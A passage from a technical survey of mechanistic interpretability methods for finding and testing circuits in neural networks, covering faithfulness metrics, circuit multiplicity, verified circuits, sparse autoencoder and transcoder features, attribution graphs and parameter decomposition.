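U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q is the change in the metric when the input changes from x_c to x_r. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding more edges raised it to about 80.

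Most of these extreme scores occur because the denominator, the model's effect, is small. Suppose that on one prompt the model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4. The gap is 0.1 and U is 0.2. On another prompt, the model's effect is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021. The gap is only 0.02, but U is 20. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the researchers found that prompts with small effects tended to have larger values of U but smaller gaps.

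They also found that the strongest edges account for a smaller share of the total on prompts with small effects, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. They consider this variation largely benign and recommend scoring such prompts more leniently.

That defence applies only to ratios. The worst failures of the published indirect-object circuit were in KL divergence, which has no such denominator, and the circuit assigned high probability to wrong names. A researcher who finds an extreme ratio should therefore check the raw difference between the outputs before deciding whether the circuit has failed.

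### Another counterfactual or another setting

Méloux and colleagues also built counterfactuals by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Small and large changes to an input can affect different components, so they recommend trying a range of noise levels.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For date ranges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement value. The median circuit, the most typical of the seven, had a Jaccard index between 0.09 and 0.57 with the other six. Yet six of the seven circuits, including the median one, disagreed with the full model on 19 to 20% of prompts. These circuits may have failed on different prompts, but their similar scores suggest that very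 different lists of edges can be about equally good.

The choice of edges isn't arbitrary, however. Varying many settings at once for date ranges in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and most of the others varied from circuit to circuit.

### Common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* combines the two kinds of check by changing a task's words but keeping its rule. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the counterfactual input, other random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to match.

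The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. They matched word lengths across the bands and added a control condition that drew words from all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new words and prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how accurately they copied the target.

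| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands have an overlap of 0.37, but circuits from repeated searches within the same band have an overlap of only 0.39. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, and most of the variation comes from repeating the search. Someone who ran only one search per band would see the overlap of 0.37 and might conclude that the model handles common and rare words differently. The circuits also work nearly as well on other bands as on their own.

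The larger models seem to contain more interchangeable routes. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches, compared with 68 to 73% in Pythia-70m. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers tested a circuit on the data from another search in the same band. ACDC has to keep one of several redundant edges, and which one it keeps can depend on slight differences in the data.

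The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were almost sufficient. In the four larger models, they closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits. This suggests searching several times and keeping the edges that most searches select. Doing this across the three searches for each condition raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

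Another test started with the edges common to all conditions, added a band's "specific" edges and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band itself. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the reported gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including many that other bands share. That would make the gain on other bands less surprising than if the test had added only band-specific edges.

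Circuits can also transfer better in one direction than the other, which an average doesn't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits having more edges. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the direction was reversed in four of the five models, so this doesn't look like a general effect of word frequency. Still, a circuit found using only common words would lose about a fifth of its accuracy on rarer ones.

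The researchers also replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as with a prompt from the same band. This shows that the stored result is interchangeable between bands, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes that result, because different computations could produce the same signal.

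The case for a single mechanism is stronger because the tests can detect two mechanisms. The researchers removed components from the small transformers trained to copy after one cue and recall after another, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The same series of tests then found differences in both edges and function.

The way a researcher tests a circuit can hide such differences. In Pythia-1.4b, restoring every outgoing edge of the circuit's components, including edges the search rejected, raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Nearly any version of the circuit looks complete when all those edges are restored, so a transfer test should restore only the circuit's own edges.

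### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

Low overlap between two circuits can mean that the model uses two mechanisms, or that both circuits describe the same mechanism in different ways. Comparing edges can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher also has to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

Rai and colleagues' circuits for addition and box problems did very badly on each other's task, so they are different mechanisms. The copying circuits for common and rare words, by contrast, transferred well despite low overlap. Pomerants and colleagues' protein circuits also transferred well between kinds of counterfactual.

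The results on templates and word frequency are compatible because changing a word's frequency leaves the sentence structure and the position of the relevant words alone, while changing a template can alter both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used agreement prompts that all had the same form, so its results don't show what happens when the form changes. Systematically testing how well circuits transfer between the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small would help decide whether the groups' circuits are really separate.

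For copying, the transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The edges also don't distinguish token positions or features within a component, so the bands could still differ at those levels.

Good transfer doesn't prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way, because different methods may agree on every input in the test.

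### Why several circuits can pass

A small network that computes XOR shows how this can happen. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let the inputs be a and b, and let the network have four units:

p = max(0, a − b), q = max(0, b − a)

s = max(0, a + b), t = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output is p + q + s − 2t, and the network answers 1 if this is above ½. Units p and q together measure how far apart the two inputs are. Units s and t together count how many inputs are on, with a subtraction when both are on. Either pair can compute XOR without the other.

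| Input (a, b) | Full network | Only p and q | Only s and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Both pairs give the right answer on all four ideal inputs, although they have no units in common. Three larger subsets also work: p, q and t; p, s and t; and q, s and t. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between the pairs because they are the same size.

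Testing more inputs doesn't show which circuit is better here, because the result depends on which inputs we choose. At (½, ½), the full network outputs 1, which matches s and t but not p and q. At (0, 10), it also outputs 1, which matches p and q but not s and t.

The result also depends on the type of ablation. The table sets the missing units to zero, but if they take their values from a counterfactual input instead, both pairs fail. For example, with x_r = (1, 1) and x_c = (0, 1), p and q correctly contribute 0, but s and t contribute 1, and the network gives the wrong answer. This stricter test shows that the network adds two mechanisms together, so neither pair fully explains it.

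Trained networks also have many circuits that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. In the four-unit network above, s takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the ideal inputs. It computes OR if we treat only 0 as "off", and AND if we treat only 2 as "on". Méloux and colleagues looked for all the ways of assigning logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 for each of the 85 circuits, or about 45,500 in total.

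They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if swapping values in the network always had the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. Even so, 159 matches passed this causal test, including some for each algorithm.

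As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. The number fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. An exhaustive search is possible only in very small networks, so in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the search covered only the last few layers. These layers had seven neurons beyond their three inputs, and the search still found 3,209 valid circuits.

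These counts are high partly because the test is lenient. Running a circuit alone amounts to setting everything else to zero. Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail a test that used counterfactual values instead, as both pairs in the four-unit network do. The researchers note that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

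Multiple explanations are a problem only for some purposes. A circuit that correctly predicts what happens when someone edits the model can be useful even if another circuit predicts it equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who claims to know which algorithm the model runs needs to rule out the alternatives, because they would make that claim false.

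### Proving agreement over a range of inputs

Every check described so far uses a limited number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with the network on every input in a continuous range, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given image. They call a circuit C input-robust if, for every input z in the range,

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

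As in the definition of patching robustness, f_G is the full network and δ is the permitted error. Here, though, α is a fixed set of values outside the circuit, and the input z varies. The verification program therefore gives the network and a copy of the circuit the same z, and bounds the difference between their outputs over the whole range of z.

The search itself is simple.

1. Start with all the network's components and put them in some order, for example from the output backwards.
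2. Remove the next component.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that the remaining circuit stays within the permitted error over the whole range.
4. If it succeeds, leave the component out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Continue until every component has had its turn.

This search is much like ACDC, but it uses a proof where ACDC uses an average over examples. Hadad and colleagues compared it with a version of the search that uses sampled inputs. For each dataset, they ran both versions on 100 batches of images and set missing components to zero. Size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and the average number of image filters for the other datasets.

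| Images | Sampled: robust circuits | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust, while most of the sampled circuits were not, even though they had passed on the images used in the search. The proved circuits usually had only a few more components, but finding them took thousands of times as long.

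Many circuits from zero and mean patching likewise failed the test of patching robustness. On MNIST, the proved circuits were also smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for means. The robustness test favours the proved circuits, since the other searches used one fixed set of replacement values and were not designed to handle a range. Still, the results show that passing with zeros or means is weak evidence that a circuit will pass with nearby values.

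A proof doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the smallest or the only one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by XOR. Their values are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The repeated values cancel, so the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is correct on every input, and removing any one component breaks it. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is correct on its own. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is also correct, and removing either or both of its components breaks it, but it is twice as large as {v₁} and shares no component with it.

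If adding components never breaks a valid circuit, the step-by-step search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues find small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Under the same condition, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group. The size of the smallest set that does so is a lower limit on circuit size, and if that set is itself a valid circuit, no smaller one exists. Some of their searches reached this limit.

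The main obstacle is that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and the experiments used small vision networks from standard verification benchmarks. Verifiers also use approximate bounds for many networks, so they may fail to prove that a component is unnecessary even when it is, which leaves the circuit larger than it needs to be.

The guarantee also covers only inputs within the range. A proof about small changes to one batch of images doesn't cover a new photograph. For language models, a range around a prompt's embeddings would consist mostly of points that don't correspond to any text, while a paraphrase could lie far outside it. So researchers would still have to test rephrased prompts separately, even with a much faster verifier.

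## Explaining ordinary text without contrastive pairs

In most of the methods so far, someone first chooses a behaviour and writes prompts for it. The resulting circuit covers those prompts and perhaps a few rephrasings. The induction study on OpenWebText used ordinary passages, but it too started from a known behaviour and examined only two heads. Other researchers take ordinary text, without choosing a behaviour first, and ask what produced the model's next token.

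Without a contrastive pair, researchers need another way to measure what a component contributes and to decide which predictions belong together. It is also less clear which inputs would test the explanation. For a circuit found on ordinary text, the only strict test may have used templates, or there may have been no test at all.

### Learned features and their errors

A head can do different jobs in different passages, as head 1.5 did in the induction study. Single neurons also tend to respond to many unrelated things. Methods for ordinary text therefore often use smaller nodes, called features, which a second network learns from the model's activations.

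One such network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. The values fᵢ(x) are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The last term, ε(x), is what the sum does not reproduce. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that crowdworkers rated such features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

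A transcoder is similar in form to an SAE, which describes what is present at one point in the network, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore replace the MLP's step of the computation, which lets researchers trace a feature back through the MLP to earlier features. Transcoders seem to be no less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two at three depths of an image generator, in both its image and text streams. With the same number of active features, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs or slightly better in all six cases.

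Suppose an activation is (4, 1) and its active features add up to (4, 0). The error term is then (0, 1). If a later component depends on the second number, a circuit without the error term will fail. Including the term makes the circuit work, but adds a node that nobody can interpret.

### Effects without a paired input

Marks and colleagues keep the errors. Their graph has a node for every feature and every error term at each token position. When they have a contrastive pair, they estimate the effect of patching each node from derivatives, much as edge attribution patching does for edges. When they have only one input, they estimate the effect of setting the node to zero:

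m(x with a = 0) − m(x) ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the node's activation and m is a metric, such as the model's loss on the next token. They use integrated gradients with ten steps because this linear estimate was too low for nodes in the earliest layers.

Zero is a less arbitrary replacement for a feature than for a head, because a feature is already zero on most text. But setting a feature to zero can reveal what a contrastive pair keeps fixed, such as a signal that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore has to include everything that contributes to the prediction, including parts that many other predictions share.

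To find behaviours without choosing them in advance, Marks and colleagues start with passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and the token that follows each passage.

1. For each example, compute a vector that reflects how the model makes the prediction. One option is the gradient of the correct token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. Predictions that rely on the same weights should have similar gradients.
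2. Cluster the vectors. Each cluster becomes a small dataset for one behaviour.
3. For each cluster, add up a feature's effects over all token positions, average over the examples, and keep the features and edges with large effects.

This produced thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M. One cluster contained passages in which the next token continues a sequence, such as "Step 4" after three numbered steps. Another contained passages in which the next token is "to" before a verb, as in "asked to". Both circuits combined several mechanisms, although each cluster looked like a single behaviour. For sequences, some features promoted the next item in general, while others detected patterns such as "A3 … A" and copied the 3. As with Rai and colleagues' groups, clustering examples together only suggests that they share a mechanism.

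Marks and colleagues did not measure how faithful these circuits were, and they call evaluating them an important open problem. They tested faithfulness on contrastive pairs for subject–verb agreement instead, built from four sentence structures. On pairs held out from the search, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's, with all other nodes fixed at their mean values. Explaining half the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison favours features, because each error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted both models. The test also skipped the first third of each circuit, where components process specific words, because the held-out sentences used different words.

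In a separate experiment on real text, Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found the features behind each classifier's decisions from single inputs, inspected them, and zeroed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. For Pythia-70M, this was 55 of 67 features. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the person's profession and gender, where 50% is chance for each.

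| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After also retraining the final layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The labels therefore predicted what the features did on biographies unlike those used to find the features, including biographies of male nurses and female professors. The experiment doesn't show that the remaining features explain how the model recognizes a profession.

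### A graph for each prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic explain one prompt at a time instead of a dataset. They build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded its mistakes and the easiest cases.

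A model whose outputs differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add error terms that make up the difference at every layer and position.
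3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values. The effect of one feature on another is now linear, apart from the threshold each feature must pass to become active.
4. Draw an edge from feature s to feature t with the weight A = a_s · w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of all the direct connections from s to t. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
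5. Remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The result is an attribution graph. The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's output on this prompt, but that is not evidence for the graph. A transcoder that always output zero would also give an exact match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to one input, so the local model is identical to the original only on that input.

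The evidence has to come from interventions in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" after the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for outputting a capital stayed about the same, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento".

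The California features came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The most specific test of the two-step explanation therefore used a contrastive pair, even though the graph came from a single prompt.

### How far the interventions reach

These interventions test the graph on the prompt that produced it, but they put the model in altered internal states. To suppress a feature, Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its activation. Features are never negative on real text, so no input would produce that state. They also kept attention patterns frozen, so they could not see effects that depend on changing where the model attends. They typically changed several features at once and reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect.

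The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects on features in those layers always match the graph. Because this match is guaranteed, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

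More systematic checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, so the graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones.

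The researchers could check the features for addition more completely because they could run all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They found features for the last digits of the numbers, others for their approximate size, and "lookup" features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. On "36+59", suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would predict. The interventions confirmed that a separate route handles the last digit, but not every step along that route.

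Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The estimate reflects their own judgement of how much they learned, so it doesn't mean that the graphs were faithful on a quarter of ordinary text. They also say that even on the successful prompts, the published mechanisms are a small fraction of what the model does.

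The failures have several causes, and frozen attention is one of the most important. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. Path patching on web text could study this step of induction, so the newer method explains less of this behaviour. Error terms are another cause. On a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to them.

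A graph of active features also omits features whose absence matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs of prompts to be important in many future analyses.

Graphs for different prompts are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Two graphs may therefore represent the same mechanism with different features, much as two edge searches can return different edges for one mechanism.

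### Attribution graphs since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text. It still makes one graph per prompt and relies on human experts to reduce each graph to a circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work by grouping related features automatically.

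Two July 2025 pieces in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* address known weaknesses. One explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. The other uses a toy model to study how transcoders can reproduce an output through the wrong mechanism.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) narrows the question to what changed when a base model became a reasoning model. Its transcoder features represent only the difference between the two models, and the base model's own computation connects those features. The graphs explain responses generated by the base model with the adapter attached, not by the reasoning model, so a researcher would have to check separately whether they hold for the reasoning model's own responses.

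More capable tools haven't removed the need for intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes, and compares the replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another organism. Even after an intervention, two mechanisms that give the same output in every test count as equally faithful, although the readable features of one may correspond to nothing in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues' tests are informative because the researchers measured the effects on the original model's output, which the transcoder doesn't control.

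### Tracing without patches

Some methods avoid unnatural states by calculating contributions from a normal run, without changing any activations. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The method learns features for the outputs of the transformer's attention layers and MLPs, then traces an active feature back to the earlier features that contributed to it.

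With attention weights held fixed, an attention layer's output is a sum, so each earlier feature has a definite share. For the attention score between two positions, the method gives a share to each pair of features, one from each position. MLPs need an approximation. If a neuron receives z and outputs z · σ(z), where σ acts as a gate, He and colleagues hold the gate at its actual value. A feature that supplies part of z then gets credit for

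(its part of z) · σ(z).

In one game, He and colleagues traced how the model computed that White had just flipped a piece. Three features, one for each of three consecutive moves along a line, contributed most to the feature for the flipped piece. The MLP seemed to combine them like an AND gate. The researchers say that their circuits apply to the inputs they examined and aren't a general account of the model.

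They compared their scores for MLPs with direct patching, which removes one feature and recomputes only that MLP. For each of 180 features from ten games, they took the five strongest contributors according to each method. The average overlap was 0.68, about what you get when the two lists share four of five contributors. This supports the individual steps, but it doesn't test whether a chain of steps controls the model's move.

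Holding the gate fixed also hides any feature that works by switching a neuron off. The method therefore fails on an OR gate, as edge attribution patching does. When both inputs are on, the method gives all the credit to a constant and none to the inputs. He et al. found a feature whose activation their method attributed mainly to constants, and they suspect an OR gate is the cause.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, need no learned features. They treat each vector in the residual stream as a sum y of incoming vectors z and score each one by its distance from the total:

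proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0).

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. The algorithm starts from the last vector before the output, keeps the edges whose importance is above a threshold, and repeats the process at the nodes those edges come from. It needs one forward pass and works for any prediction. On 50 indirect-object prompts it took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC.

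The routes for indirect objects included most of the heads in the published circuit, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt. These general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. They therefore still used contrastive prompts to isolate what was specific to the task.

They also argue that patching depends too much on the chosen contrast. In the date-range task, heads that mattered for an ordinary starting year mattered about as much when the year ended in 01, the contrast used in the original study, but less when it ended in 00. This doesn't contradict the patching results, because a head can contribute equally on two inputs while carrying different information on each, and patching measures the effect of that difference.

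Without an intervention, we can't tell whether a large contribution has any effect. Suppose z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), which sum to y = (3, 1). Their proximities to y are 3 and 1, so z₁ is rated three times as important as z₂. But if the next component reads only the second number, its output depends entirely on z₂. Patching z₁ would reveal this.

The method was fast enough for Ferrando and Voita to examine much more varied text. When Llama 2-7B processed 1,000 sentences of web text, heads that attend to the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers. Heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text. At the first full stop in a passage, most of the middle layers contributed almost nothing. Ferrando and Voita also examined the weights of some specialized heads and found support for their roles. For example, heads active on code promote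 programming terms. This evidence agrees with the routes but doesn't show how removing those heads would affect the model's predictions.

*The Same But Different* (2024) used information flow routes alongside path patching. It notes that the routes need no minimal pairs but tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that their distance from the full model averaged 0.59 on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama-3.1, where 0 is ideal. Random edge scores gave 0.74 on the science questions. The test puts counterfactual values outside the circuit, so it penalizes a method that uses up edges on components common to both inputs. Even so, the result shows that these routes are a weak guide to what changes the answer between two prompts.

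### Five ordinary prompts in GPT-2 small

In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes a project for the research programme SPAR that tried to explain ordinary predictions with SAE features. His team wanted either to explain some natural behaviour completely or to show how such explanations fail. They used the single-input method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 small, scoring each feature by its activation times the derivative of the loss and keeping the highest-scoring features at each stage of the network. They then estimated how much each feature affected the loss through later features, and subtracted indirect effects to avoid counting them twice.

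The team's standard was that each node and edge should add to the explanation as one reads back from the output. They began with the most influential feature just before each prediction.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
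| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

The team counted only the first and fourth as correct. For those two, they looked at the three earlier features with the strongest edges into the top feature. In each case, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. That third feature was the same for both the bracket and "question". The edges didn't explain either prediction, so the team judged the attempt a failure.

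This tested whether people could understand the graphs, which may still have identified features that affect the output. Udell reports that removing features with a clear meaning had sensible effects. The sample is also very small. A method that gave insight on a quarter of prompts, as attribution graphs did for Lindsey and colleagues, would fail on five in a row about 24% of the time.

Udell concludes that separate approximations at each layer can't be joined into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary. The experiment can't establish this, because Anthropic's method also uses transcoders instead of SAEs, many more features, and groups that researchers assemble by hand.

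### Feature masks in Gemma 9B

A narrower approach had more success. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. It then learns a mask over their features, much as edge-mask training does for edges, so that the remaining features reproduce the model's logit difference. It replaces every other feature with its mean value at that token position.

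The method leaves out error terms because they make bad autoencoders look better. When an SAE reconstructs less, its error node carries more of the information, so the circuit needs fewer features to reach a given score. Without error nodes, all the information that passes through an SAE has to go through its features. Using only four SAEs keeps the accumulated error small enough for the model to work.

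The tasks all used templated text and covered subject–verb agreement, indirect objects, and predicting the output of short Python programs. Learned masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients at every size, and one circuit reached 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. On a task about looking up names in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the performance.

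These circuits show what information the model needs at four depths but not how or where it computes that information. This makes them a bad fit for indirect objects, because a name needs its own feature at every SAE it passes through, even if nothing happens to it in between. The circuit therefore fills up with features for individual names.

In the dictionary task, the model has to return a person's age if the name is a key in the dictionary and predict an error message if it isn't. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, and these responded to any repetition, including names that weren't keys. This suggested that the model would make a mistake if the name occurred in the dictionary as a value. The researchers tested this by swapping the names and ages and asking for "Ethan", which should cause an error. The full model gave a probability of 66% to "1", the first digit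 of Ethan's age, and only 8% to the start of an error message.

Here the explanation predicted what the unaltered model would do on a new input, so no patched state could have produced the result. But this was only one prompt, and the swap also makes the dictionary look unusual. Testing the model on a lookup of a name that appears nowhere in the same dictionary would show whether the repetition caused the mistake.

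## Learning explanations that change with the input

An edge mask gives one list of parts for a whole dataset, while an attribution graph explains one prompt at a time. Parameter decomposition learns a single set of parts from ordinary inputs, along with a function that predicts which parts the network needs on each input. These parts are pieces of the network's weights instead of heads, edges or features.

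### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method known as SPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the activation a with v_c and outputs u_c multiplied by that number. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because networks can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

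For each input x, a small trained network predicts the causal importance g_c(x) of each subcomponent, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The mask therefore falls between g_c(x) and 1. If three subcomponents have importances of 1, 0.6 and 0, one draw might give masks of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, and another 1, 0.65 and 0.9. The network should give the same output both times. An importance of 0 is a strong claim, because it means that removing any amount of the subcomponent on this input leaves the output unchanged, however much of the other unneeded subcomponents is removed.

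Training minimizes four terms:

loss = L_weights + β₁ L_random + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ_c g_c(x)^p.

The first term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second compares the outputs of the masked and original networks, and the third does the same while masking one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the importance network could set every g to 1, and masking would have no effect.

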